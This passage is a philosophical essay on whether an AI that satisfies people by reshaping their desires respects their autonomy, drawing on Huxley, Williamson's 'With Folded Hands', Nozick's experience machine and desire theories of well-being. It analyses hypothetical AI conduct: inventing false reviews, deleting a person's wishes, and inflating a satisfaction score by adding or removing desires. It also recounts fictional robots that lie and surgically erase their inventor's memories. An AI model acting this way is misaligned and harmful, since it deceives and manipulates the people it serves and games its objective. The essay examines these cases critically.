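# Engineered Preferences and Autonomy: Objections to an AI That Gives People What They Want by Shaping What They Want

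## The question and the argument behind it

An engineered preference is one that another agent deliberately brought about in a person, or that a system produced because doing so served the system's objective. Philosophers have long argued about such preferences using hypnotists and indoctrinating governments as examples. Artificial intelligence adds a possible new example, a system whose job is to leave people satisfied and which has some latitude in how it does so. Such a system can change the world to fit what people want, change what they experience or believe, or change the wants themselves. If everyone ends up content, it is hard to say what anyone has lost. Many people still feel sure that something has gone wrong, and they usually explain this in terms of autonomy, meaning roughly a person's government of their own life.

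### Three ways to satisfy Mara

Suppose that a woman called Mara has wanted to write a good novel for years and has half a draft. She also has a very capable AI whose task is to make sure she is satisfied. The AI could help her write the book by reading her chapters, showing her where the plot is slow, and arguing with her about the ending until the novel is good. It could leave the draft as it is and use invented reviews to convince her that what she has written is already good. Or it could remove her wish to write the novel, so that one morning she looks at the manuscript, feels little, and goes out to the garden.

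Mara is content in every version, but only the honest help gives her what she wanted. This is easy to miss because both people and preferences can be called "satisfied". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of one thing against another. The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that in economics the comparison is total, a judgement that one thing is better than another all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes both that account and the need for any such definition in economics, but Mara's case doesn't depend on which side is right. She prefers a life in which she writes a good novel to one with more free evenings and no novel. That preference is satisfied when the world is as she wants it to be, whether or not she feels or knows it. The false reviews therefore delight Mara but leave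 her preference unsatisfied. If she had written a good novel and died believing it a failure, her preference would have been satisfied despite her disappointment.

The comparative definition also helps with the removed wish, which seems to leave no preference to satisfy. Mara used to rank the novel above the free evenings. Now she ranks the evenings higher, which is a new preference that the AI created and can satisfy with almost no effort. The AI might instead leave her indifferent between the two, but she still has to do something with her evenings, and whatever she now prefers to writing, she prefers because of what the AI did. The false reviews work on her beliefs, and they raise the somewhat different question of whether anything matters to a person beyond how life seems from the inside, which Robert Nozick posed with his imaginary experience machine.

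### Going well and being respected

Whether Mara's life goes well is a separate question from whether the AI has respected her. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, treats the general forms of these questions as central to ethics, asking what it is to live a flourishing life and what we owe to others. People who write about AI often fail to separate the two. On Tasioulas's reading, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this mistake in *Human Compatible*, where well-being consists entirely in the fulfilment of human preferences and the basic moral duty is to maximise it. If that were right, respect would require nothing further. The AI would treat people correctly if and only if it left their combined preferences as fully satisfied as it could.

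The two questions can have different answers, though. Perhaps writing makes Mara wretched. She has little talent, she sees nobody, and she has been stuck on chapter nine since the spring. Taking away her wish to write might well improve her life, but one could still think the AI had no business doing it. Honest help might be entirely respectful and still lead her to spend ten more years on a bad book.

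Another objection to removing the wish does not depend on respect. Tasioulas complains that theories equating well-being with an end state, such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, let the person be entirely passive, since a government could produce that state by putting a happiness drug into the water supply. Tasioulas holds that successful engagement in valuable pursuits is at the core of well-being. If so, Mara in her garden may have lost something that was good for her, regardless of who or what took it. Whether or not a defender of the AI accepts this objection about how her life goes, they must still answer the charge of disrespect.

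### What autonomy means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) defines individual autonomy as the capacity to be one's own person, living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own and that are not the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. For most purposes, to be autonomous is to govern one's life by motives and judgements that are one's own. This differs from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting. Nothing stops Mara from writing after the AI has removed her wish to write, but autonomy concerns the desires that would lead her to write.

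The philosopher Joel Feinberg found at least four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over themselves. We can set the ideal aside, since few people, if any, live up to it. Mara is autonomous in some of the other senses but not in all of them.

- **Capacity.** Mara can still weigh up a job offer or see through a bad argument. An AI with a fine enough instrument could take out one wish and leave her general ability to reflect and choose exactly as it was.
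- **Condition.** She may have that ability and yet, in this part of her life, be following a motive that isn't hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy allows for local failures of this kind. An addicted smoker can be an autonomous person in general and have no control over this one habit.
- **Claim on others.** Mara has a right to decide certain things about herself. Someone can violate that right without damaging any ability of hers, much as a trespasser can cross a field and leave the grass unharmed.

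The objection to engineered preferences appeals mainly to the condition and the claim. Showing that Mara thinks as clearly as she ever did doesn't answer it, because the objector doesn't need to argue that her capacity was impaired.

Theories of autonomy usually require competence, which covers rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, the property that makes a desire count as the person's own. Mara is competent, but it is unclear whether her desires are authentic, and the theories disagree about what authenticity is.

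### The argument

The objection takes four premises.

1. The AI produced the desire by a process that did not run through the person's own judgement.
2. A desire produced in that way is not the person's own.
3. Satisfying a desire that is not the person's own does not respect the person's autonomy.
4. Consent or later approval does not repair this.

An AI that makes people content by engineering their desires therefore fails to respect their autonomy, no matter how content they are or how sincerely they thank it. This conclusion does not settle whether they are better off.

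Premise (1) is true only in some cases. Suppose the AI collects honest reports from twenty readers, all of whom liked Mara's letters more than her fiction, and Mara thinks about this for a month and gives up the novel. The AI caused the change, but Mara used her own judgement, so the premise is false. If the AI rewrites her motivation while she sleeps, the premise is true. The premise is harder to assess if the AI passes on only honest reports, but chooses the discouraging ones and delivers them on days when Mara is tired. She still uses her own judgement, but on evidence the AI has selected.

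Under premise (2), a desire's history matters, as well as its content and how it feels to have it. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) illustrates the intuition behind this with an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is a more relaxed one, until the dean hypnotises her and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. Most people still judge that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's is not. The premise can't rest on outside causes alone because, as Bales points out, everybody's desires have those, and people are ordinarily autonomous. Anyone defending the premise must therefore explain which processes disqualify a desire and why upbringing isn't one of them.

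The third premise connects ownership with respect. Ordinarily, giving people what they want lets them direct what happens. But when the AI creates Mara's want and then satisfies it, the AI, rather than Mara, directs what happens. Someone might reply that a want is a reason to help whatever its origin, as a headache is. That is consistent with the premise, which is only that such help doesn't amount to respect for her autonomy.

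Premise (4) contains two claims that need separate defences. The usual case against later approval is that the approving judgement may be as tainted as the desire it approves. Philosophers have raised this objection to theories on which a desire becomes a person's own when she endorses it, meaning that she approves on reflection of having it. An AI that can change what Mara wants can also change her opinion of having been changed. Consent beforehand is harder for the objector to dismiss. Mara's judgement is still her own when she consents, and if she asks the AI to remove the wish, the change seems to have gone through her judgement after all, which would make premise (1) false. The objector then has to argue either that her consent was defective, perhaps because the AI controlled everything that led up to it (as in the online novella "Friendship is Optimal"), or that nobody's consent can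 make this sort of change permissible. A reader who accepts the other premises but rejects this one is left with a more modest objection, that the AI should have asked first.

### Conditioned castes and protective machines

Two works of fiction imagined most of this before computers could do any of it. In *Brave New World*, Huxley (1932) described a World State that grows its citizens in bottles and fits each caste to its work. The director of the London hatchery tells his students that all conditioning aims at "making people like their unescapable social destiny." In the nursery, the students watch nurses set out roses and picture books for eight-month-old babies of the Delta caste. As the babies reach for them, a nurse sets off sirens and then electric shocks. After two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. Because a love of nature "keeps no factories busy",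 the State trains the masses to hate the countryside but love country sports that need elaborate equipment.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, older children hear recorded lessons about their caste as they sleep, a hundred and twenty times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months. The director of the conditioning center boasts that these suggestions eventually make up the mind that judges and desires, in adults as well as children. When members of the Delta caste reflect on their position and approve of it, they use faculties that the State supplied. In a 1946 foreword to the novel, Huxley described the efficient totalitarian state as one whose slaves need no coercion "because they love their servitude."

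Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947) is a story without a tyrant. Its small black robots, the humanoids, sincerely follow their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They use every method open to Mara's AI to satisfy people. They cook, clean and rebuild houses overnight. In the later part of the story, reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, they also lie and perform surgery. When Sledge, the engineer who invented them, tries and fails to destroy the central brain that runs them, they surgically remove his memories and tell his friend Underhill that they have cured a tumour that caused delusions. Sledge, now cheerful, thinks that whoever designed the machines did a wonderful job.

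An old order forbids the humanoids to touch Sledge unless he requests it. After he collapses, one of them asks whether he accepts their total service, and he whispers that he does. Underhill, as a humanoid drives him home from the hospital, says in terror that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation. So the story contains a formal consent and a declaration of approval, but neither is good evidence of what the man who gave it wants.

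It also contains a case that the four premises may not cover. Underhill's daughter Gay, who had dreamed of being a great musician, gives up the violin because she could never play as well as the machines. Her wish faded in response to the options around her, without anyone tampering with it, so the result is an adaptive preference. An AI that wrote excellent novels in an afternoon might unintentionally end Mara's wish in the same way.

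Huxley's Deltas were conditioned at eight months old, so they had almost no earlier desires to overwrite. Sledge and Mara did have earlier desires. If shaping desires is wrong because it destroys what a person already cared about, Sledge has more to object to than the Deltas do. If it is wrong because one agent writes another's desires for its own purposes, the Deltas may have the stronger objection.

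### The view that nobody has a complaint

The opposing view is that a satisfied person has no complaint. Its best advocate is Mustapha Mond, a World Controller in Huxley's novel, who debates John, a young man from outside the State. Mond says people are happy: "they get what they want, and they never want what they ..." Work that would drive a member of the top caste mad is no sacrifice for an Epsilon, a member of the lowest, because the Epsilon likes it. Mond contrasts this with Cyprus, which the Controllers once settled with twenty-two thousand top-caste citizens, who were left to run their own affairs. Within six years the settlers were fighting a civil war, and when nineteen thousand of them were dead, the survivors asked the Controllers to take the island back. When John protests that the State's pleasures degrade people, Mond asks from what position, since the citizens lack nothing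 by their own standards and the standards John applies are only his own.

The same reasoning applies to Mara, who has no unmet wish in her garden. Last week she would have protested, but the wish behind that protest is gone, so the abandoned draft is not a loss to anyone who now exists. On this view, friends who are indignant on her behalf are only expressing their own preference for novels.

While arguing against the creation of AI servants that enjoy serving, Bales rejects a principle that would support Mond, namely that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off, on balance, than they would otherwise have been. In Bales's counterexample, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. This can be wrong even if no one ends up worse off. Mond's side can reply that the wife still wants to choose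 her own dinner and would mind if she learned what had happened, whereas Mara may not mind even if she is told everything. The restaurant case shows that an act can be wrong without harming anyone, but not yet that it can be wrong when the victim knows all the facts and has no objection.

John stops disputing that the citizens are happy and claims "the right to be unhappy." Mond lists what comes with it, including hunger, cancer and constant fear of tomorrow, and John claims all of that too. He claims it for himself. Earlier in the novel, he threw the Deltas' ration of soma, the State's pleasure drug, out of a hospital window and shouted that they were free, and they attacked him.

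## What the experience machine shows

Mond's defence of the World State assumes that a loss nobody feels is no loss. The best-known attack on that assumption is *The Experience Machine*, a four-paragraph passage in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick imagines neuropsychologists who stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library drawn from other people's lives, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are inside, you think it is all really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so you needn't stay out for their sake. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

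Nozick expects you to refuse. The argument that most later writers have taken from the passage has three premises.

1. If nothing matters to how well a person's life goes except how it feels from the inside, then a person thinking only of their own good has no reason to refuse a machine that would make it feel better.
2. The machine would make it feel better.
3. Such a person does have a reason to refuse.

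It follows that something matters besides experience. In this version of the argument, the second premise is true by stipulation, and most of the dispute is about the third. Other readers have found other arguments in the passage, and Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, suggests that it may work as a kind of Rorschach test.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, we want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Mara, for example, wants to feel that she has finished a good novel because she wants to finish one. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor cowardly. That seems overstated, since a brave woman is still brave when she is asleep, and it isn't obvious why the tank should be different.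 Third, the machine confines us to a world no deeper than people can construct. This will matter most to readers who hope for contact with something deeper, such as a god.

### The transformation machine and the result machine

Someone moved by the second reason might ask for a better machine, so Nozick imagines a transformation machine. It turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, provided that you would still be you. If you wish you were braver, it makes you really brave. Nozick thinks nobody would use this machine and then plug into the experience machine, and concludes that something matters besides experience and character. Perhaps it is making a difference to the world. He therefore imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result that you would have produced. For Mara, it would produce the novel she would have written, on sale in shops, with real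 readers who may or may not like it.

Suppose that Mara uses all three machines. She has a writer's experiences and character, and the book exists. Nozick is most disturbed that these machines live our lives for us, and he suggests that perhaps we want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality." He elaborates very little, remarking only that this connects with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge. The connection with knowledge is helpful because, on a causal account, a true belief is knowledge only if the facts produced it in the right way. Similarly, a trait or an achievement might belong to someone's life only if it came about through that person.

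This matters more for engineered preferences than the tank does. When an AI removes Mara's wish to write and she takes up gardening, she stays in contact with reality, prunes real roses herself, and is a definite sort of person, so none of the three reasons plainly applies to her. The complaint that a machine has lived part of her life for her might still apply, because coming to care about something is arguably part of living, and the AI did that for her.

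Nozick's text gives limited support for taking the complaint that far. He considers the transformation machine only together with the tank, and many people who would refuse the tank might gladly accept an afternoon's treatment for cowardice. The machine's user also chooses a new character based on what they already want to be, whereas the AI chose Mara's for her.

A 2018 survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suggests that people don't refuse the experience machine because they dislike any artificial change to themselves. Only 29% accepted the machine, but 53% accepted an experience pill and 89% a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the experience pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so those who took it would give up appropriate feelings but not reality. The functioning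 pill requires neither sacrifice, and it leaves people better able to get what they already want. Neither pill replaces one want with another, so we can learn little about Mara's case from the survey.

### Removing the desire for reality first

The thought experiment is a problem for theories on which only mental states matter to well-being. The most famous is hedonism, the view that a person's well-being depends entirely on pleasure and pain. A hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life, but only because of the pleasure or other good feelings it brings.

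Someone who thinks well-being is getting what one prefers seems to have an easy answer. Most people want to write novels and have friends, and the tank only makes them believe they have done these things. Their preferences go unsatisfied, as Mara's did when the AI invented her reviews.

That answer works only as long as the person goes on wanting reality. Suppose that before Mara enters the tank, the neuropsychologists remove every desire she has about the world outside her own mind, so that she wants only a certain course of experience. The machine then satisfies her completely. For anyone whose desires concern only mental states, a preference theory has the same implications as a mental state theory (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Some people want to plug in without any such operation, and the preference theorist apparently has to say that they would be better off inside. Bramble's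 *The Experience Machine* (2016) questions the conventional wisdom that desire-based theories escape the problem. Lowe and Stenberg's *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017) argues that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for these theories.

The preference theorist might reply that we should judge the operation by the desires Mara had before it, and that by this standard it was bad for her. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, objects that by this rule far too much would count as a mistake, including each of us abandoning the desires we had as children. If we judge by the later desires instead, the best desires to acquire seem to be those that are easiest to satisfy, and the very best those that the world already satisfies. Forrester's desire machine gives people such desires through minor neurosurgery, after which they want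 everything that actually happens. They suffer no illusion and need no tank, but they become lethargic because there is nothing they want to change. Forrester thinks this is arguably worse than the experience machine, because these people are pitiable for what they have become and not merely for their circumstances.

Nozick would not have used the preference theorist's answer anyway. In his later book *The Examined Life* (1989), he holds that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it" and that we desire it because it is important. On that view, Mara in the tank still lacks something important even after the operation. But Mond's question to John applies again, because she lacks it only by a standard she no longer shares.

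Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, objects to the test itself, arguing that it presupposes the preference theory. People's choices show what is good for them only if getting what they prefer is what makes a life good, so the results can't support that theory, and anyone who rejects the theory shouldn't accept the test. I think the better reply on Nozick's behalf is that a choice can be evidence that something is valuable without making it valuable, just as a crowd outside a restaurant is evidence that the food is good. The strength of that evidence depends on people's reasons for choosing as they do.

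### Why people refuse

Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can't prove that reality is valuable, just as the popularity of wealth doesn't prove that everyone ought to value it. The value of reality is at most the best explanation of the refusals, and a rival explanation would weaken the argument.

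Some of the refusals rest on reasons that the case rules out. About a third of the students who refused seemed to reject one of its stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine would fail. Another 9% said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense* (Löhr 2018) reports evidence that philosophers do no better than laypeople. Failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

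The rival explanation critics have pressed hardest is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) illustrates it with students who were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped, although swapping was free. The same bias may explain why people prefer their present lives to the experience machine.

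The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene wrote a version of the case to bring this out. You wake in a white room with a steel device on your head, and a woman in a white coat tells you that the year is 2659. The life you remember is a programme you chose forty years ago. Her company interrupts it every ten years to check that you are satisfied, and the last three times you decided to carry on. If you carry on again, you will forget the interruption and find your friends, loved ones and projects where you left them. Greene attributes any difference in how you feel about this case and Nozick's to status quo bias. But the cases differ in other ways. If you leave now, you lose everyone you know, and a sensible person might count your three earlier decisions as evidence for staying.

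In a 2010 paper, Felipe De Brigard reported testing a similar reversal on 72 undergraduates. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Of the students told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to be unplugged, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum security prison and 50% of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

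The 13% is easy to misread, because the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as the result of reversing the case and doesn't mention the prison. Anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison and still value reality. The Monaco result is more interesting, since wealth didn't make reality more attractive, but each group had only 24 students, and the difference between 54% and 50% is one student. The 54% is also a problem for De Brigard's explanation. If attachment to the familiar were all that kept people out of Nozick's machine, most of those already inside should have wanted to stay, but slightly more than half chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about.

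Another philosopher, Basil Smith, denies that the attachment is a bias. Weijers (2019) reports in *There's No Place Like Home* that Smith thinks it is rational to hold on to particular people and places that one values. A man who won't exchange his wife for a slightly more agreeable stranger isn't making the same mistake as a student who overvalues a mug because he owns it.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42% said that the best thing for themselves would be to accept a permanent place in a machine. A further 101 people read the same story with the addition that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68% of these said they should accept. Weijers takes this as bad news for the value of reality. It seems at least as good a result for Nozick, though. Both versions of the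 machine offered simulated and improved copies of the person's favourite people. What changed was whether the real ones were still available outside, and if that made the difference, then many respondents cared about something other than their experiences. (Some may instead have reasoned that if all their friends had chosen the machine, it was probably good.)

### Fairer comparisons

Weijers's earlier study also tried to build a case without the bias. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose the machine or reality for good. Of roughly eighty students, about 55% said that he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would have plugged into Nozick's. Weijers attributes 12 points of the difference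 to evening out the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing various irrelevant factors. Weijers concludes only that this fairer case gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the machine offers Boris far more pleasure than reality does. Someone could value reality for its own sake and still think this much pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people recruited online said he should choose reality. Eden Lin had already recommended comparing two lives that feel the same, because they then differ only in whether they are real, and nobody has to imagine leaving the life they have.

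Respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this mistake severely undermines the study. That is too harsh, since Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most expressed a view on which reality matters in itself. A second objection is harder to answer. If people can have reality without giving up any pleasure, even a nearly convinced hedonist should choose it, in case hedonism is wrong. The written explanations don't sound much like such hedging, but the study doesn't measure how much pleasure people would give up for reality. For that we have to go back to the cases that involve a sacrifice, where opinion is much more divided.

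Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise a different problem with such comparisons. A person who really writes novels and makes discoveries does some good for others, so we may rank that life higher because it is morally better, not because it is better for the person living it. Participants in both Boris studies were told to ignore the effects on others, but it is hard to know how far anyone can do that.

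Kelly Inglis's universal pure pleasure machine is the least informative about whether people value contact with reality. It gives every sentient being a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. In *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes. Inglis concludes that hedonism fails, but the question concerns an ideal future for everyone, which invites a moral judgement. The machine also lacks the experiences of love and work that Nozick's provides, so even somebody who thought that only experience matters could turn it down if they valued variety in experience as well as pleasure.

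De Brigard (2025) returns to the debate in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, where he explains people's refusal to plug in by status quo bias and risk aversion. He adds the example of Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But these users know the world is virtual, and the characters they meet are often controlled by real people, so they may well have the contact with others that Nozick's tank removes.

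Nozick's later book has an example that avoids much of this trouble because it needs no machine. We would not want our children to have a very satisfying life that rested on deceptions they would never detect, with critics and friends pretending to admire their work and laughing at it in private. The AI did nearly this to Mara with its invented reviews. Moral disapproval of the deceivers could still influence our reaction, but we don't have to imagine a tank or worry about a power cut, and attachment to the status quo is unlikely to be the only reason for our reluctance.

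### Volunteers and victims

Suppose Nozick is right and life in the tank is a poor one. Mond can no longer defend what the State does just by pointing out that everybody feels fine. Nozick draws a similar conclusion about animals at the end of the 1974 passage, where he says we can't assume that their felt experiences are the only limit on what we may do to them. But a poor life doesn't show that anyone has treated the person badly. In Nozick's story, you know what the tank is, decide whether to go in, and choose the programme. If you make a mistake about your own good, it may be nobody's fault but yours.

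In Kieran Setiya's retelling on Substack, the person in the machine is a "victim, unaware that they've been plugged in". This victim and Nozick's volunteer could have the same experiences for the same number of years and be equally cut off from the world. Nozick's reasons for staying out apply to both lives. Yet the victim has a complaint against whoever plugged them in, and the volunteer has none, or at least not the same one. The complaint must therefore depend on something other than how poor life in the machine is.

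Rescuing people from the machine can also be disrespectful. De Brigard's man in sunglasses asks people first, but the woman in the white coat might decide that reality was better for her clients and disconnect one of them without asking. Even if this gave the client everything Nozick values, it would override a choice the client had made three times.

Whether the volunteers would be free is a separate question. In the survey of 140 people, those who had felt depressed more of the time in the past week were more likely to say that they should accept the machine, although Weijers warns that the analysis tested many variables without correcting for their number. Nozick suggests in 1989 that a person on the machine would not make any choices, and certainly no free ones. The 1974 machine lets its users out every two years to choose again, but someone who enters the later one for life gives up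 that chance. They would no longer govern their own life, even though nobody had violated their right to decide how to live it.

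## Does satisfying an engineered desire benefit the person?

Mara in her garden has what she now wants. Nobody is deceiving her and the roses are real, so the usual objection to the experience machine gives us little reason to pity her. If she has still lost out, it may be because satisfying a desire that an AI gave her does her no good, or less good than finishing the novel would have. This is hardest to explain on theories in which a person's good consists in getting what they want.

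### Actual desires and informed desires

The simplest version of the desire theory, stated in Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and what is bad in itself for them is not getting it. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) explains how to calculate the value of a life on this view. Only basic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake, so wanting to switch on the CD player in order to hear a band adds nothing to wanting to hear the band. Each satisfied desire adds to the total in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated one subtracts in the same way. The desire and its object must also overlap in time, so if the AI finished Mara's novel a week after removing her wish to write it, the book would be worth nothing to her.

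This is an actual-desire theory because it counts whatever people in fact want, including a thirsty man's wish to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. An informed-desire theory counts only what he would want in better conditions. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, quotes the philosopher Richard Arneson's description of those conditions: thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. The thirsty man would then not want to drink from the river. Heathwood thinks the actual-desire theory can handle the case without adding these conditions, because the drink is good in itself but bad overall, since the illness that follows will frustrate many other desires.

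An informed-desire theory can discount some engineered desires. Suppose the AI put Mara off writing by showing her forged rejection letters, and she came to want a quiet life instead. The theory gives this new desire little weight because she would return to writing if she learned the truth. But if the AI altered her motivation directly, she has no false belief to correct. She could learn everything about the novel, the AI and her own brain, think it over calmly, and still want the quiet life. We could ask what the unaltered Mara would have wanted with full information, but that already gives her earlier preferences priority over her later ones, which the demand for information can't justify.

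Heathwood says that an objectionable origin is not enough by itself to make a desire defective. He gives the example of a man who, after a night of infomercials, wants nothing more than a Flowbee Vacuum Haircut System. Often such a desire is gone by the time the product arrives, and then getting it does the man no good. Or he may have overspent to buy it, which makes the purchase bad for him overall. But if he can afford it and is still pleased with it, Heathwood says he is better off.

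In "Preferences" (*Encyclopedia of Social Theory*, 2006), the philosopher Christoph Fehige describes a problem with adding a rule to the desire theory that brainwashed desires don't count. If preferences have to meet some normative standard before they can make anything good, then value doesn't reduce to preference after all. The desire theory was attractive partly because it let people's own wants set the standard.

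### Raising the score

An AI whose task is to leave people satisfied might keep a score, and a lot depends on what it adds up. Suppose Mara has ten equally strong desires, of which four are satisfied and six, including the one about the novel, are not. The AI could give her ninety more that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire that the kettle be blue, which it already is. It could also delete the six unsatisfied desires, or do the work needed to satisfy them.

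| What the AI does | Desires satisfied | Satisfied minus frustrated | Share satisfied | Counting frustrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 10 | −2 | 40% | −6 |
| Adds 90 easy desires | 94 of 100 | +88 | 94% | −6 |
| Deletes the 6 frustrated desires | 4 of 4 | +4 | 100% | 0 |
| Satisfies the original 10 | 10 of 10 | +10 | 100% | 0 |

When all desires are equally strong, Heathwood's total is the number satisfied minus the number frustrated. On that measure, Mara does far better if the AI gives her ninety new desires, like one for a blue kettle, and satisfies them than if it satisfies everything she originally wanted. The percentage of desires satisfied is harder to inflate by adding desires, but it is the same whether the AI deletes her six frustrated desires or satisfies them. An AI that added the ninety and deleted the six would reach 94 of 94 and match or beat honest help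 in every column. An AI could also raise the total without adding or deleting any desires. Doubling the strength of the four satisfied desires and halving the strength of the six frustrated ones would raise it from −2 to +5.

Zinke gives an extreme case, a preference adjustment machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates a maximally strong preference for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, the user passionately wants that to be so. Forrester's desire machine, from the debate about Nozick, is much the same, but Zinke is concerned with morality as well as well-being. If the right action is the one that maximises preference satisfaction, then you ought to connect everyone to the machine.

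One objection is that most people want nobody to tamper with their wants, so the machine frustrates a strong preference as soon as it starts. Zinke replies that the machine can avoid this by starting with the highest preference. If a higher preference protects the one against tampering, the machine removes the higher one first, then the one against tampering, and only then the wish to be a novelist. A preference that protects itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish, can't be changed without violating it, but that is only one frustrated preference against an enormous number of satisfied ones.

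Zinke accepts changing people's preferences in some cases. In one of her examples, a teenager named Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve, and it seems kind to interest her in painting or punk instead. Later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains while her husband wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Zinke therefore considers a rule that we should change people's preferences only when satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, Mara's case would depend entirely on whether the novel is hopeless or merely difficult. The rule is sensible, but Zinke admits that a pure preference utilitarian has no reason to adopt it. Its rationale seems to come from ideas like autonomy, or authorship of one's preferences, which have no natural place in a theory on which only the amount of satisfaction matters.

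### An addict with ample supplies

Perhaps the desires in the blue kettle example seem worthless only because they are silly. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) uses one very strong desire instead. Somebody who knows that you accept a theory of this sort tells you he is going to improve your life, then injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning after that, you wake up craving another dose. The craving is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have all the drug you will ever need. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

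You would rather not be an addict, and you will go on regretting that you are, but the regret may be quite mild, since the only inconveniences are a moment lost each morning and having to carry supplies. If each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and each day's regret a strength of 2, you gain 8 a day, or 2,920 a year, and the man with the syringe was right. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible, and so will most readers.

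Parfit uses pain to show that the obvious repair, ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, fails. Someone in agony strongly wants to be out of that state, but would prefer not to have this desire, because without it the state wouldn't be painful. Ignoring the desire would therefore imply that being in agony isn't bad for them.

Parfit's solution is to reject summative theories, which add up all of a person's desires, and count only global preferences. A preference is global if it is about your whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict and, afterwards, would prefer to stop being one, and both of these preferences count. The theory leaves out the morning cravings because you already took them into account when you formed your preferences about the addiction.

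Parfit supports this with a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living. If the long life lasts enough days, its small satisfactions add up to more than the short life's total, yet he does not believe the long life is better. Small satisfactions add up here much as they do in the 94-out-of-100 case.

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, rejects both arguments. He compares the fifty superb years with a life twice as long and about 95% as good at each moment, which seems clearly better. A life twice as long again and only slightly less good seems better still, and repeating the step eventually leads to the drab life. Parfit could resist by denying that "better than" carries over from step to step, as a few philosophers do, but that is a lot to give up for a theory of well-being.

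Heathwood doubts that the addict case is possible as described. The addict badly wants the injection, knows he is getting it, and still wants it while he gets it, yet is supposed to feel no pleasure. That conflicts with Parfit's own view that an experience is pleasant when the person having it wants it. If the injections are pleasant, the supposed addiction looks like a fondness for morning coffee in someone who never runs out of it. The wish to be free of it would then be like the guilt about innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing can leave. Heathwood also finds the notion of a global desire unclear. Wanting to become a philosopher isn't a desire about one's whole life, and a person can consider even a single morning's injection as a whole.

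This is a strong reply to the addiction case, but it may not help the desire theory much. It makes the case acceptable by adding pleasure back in, and a hedonist would say that only the pleasure benefited the addict. To test whether satisfying a created desire has any value by itself, we need a case in which nobody feels anything.

### Creating a desire in order to satisfy it

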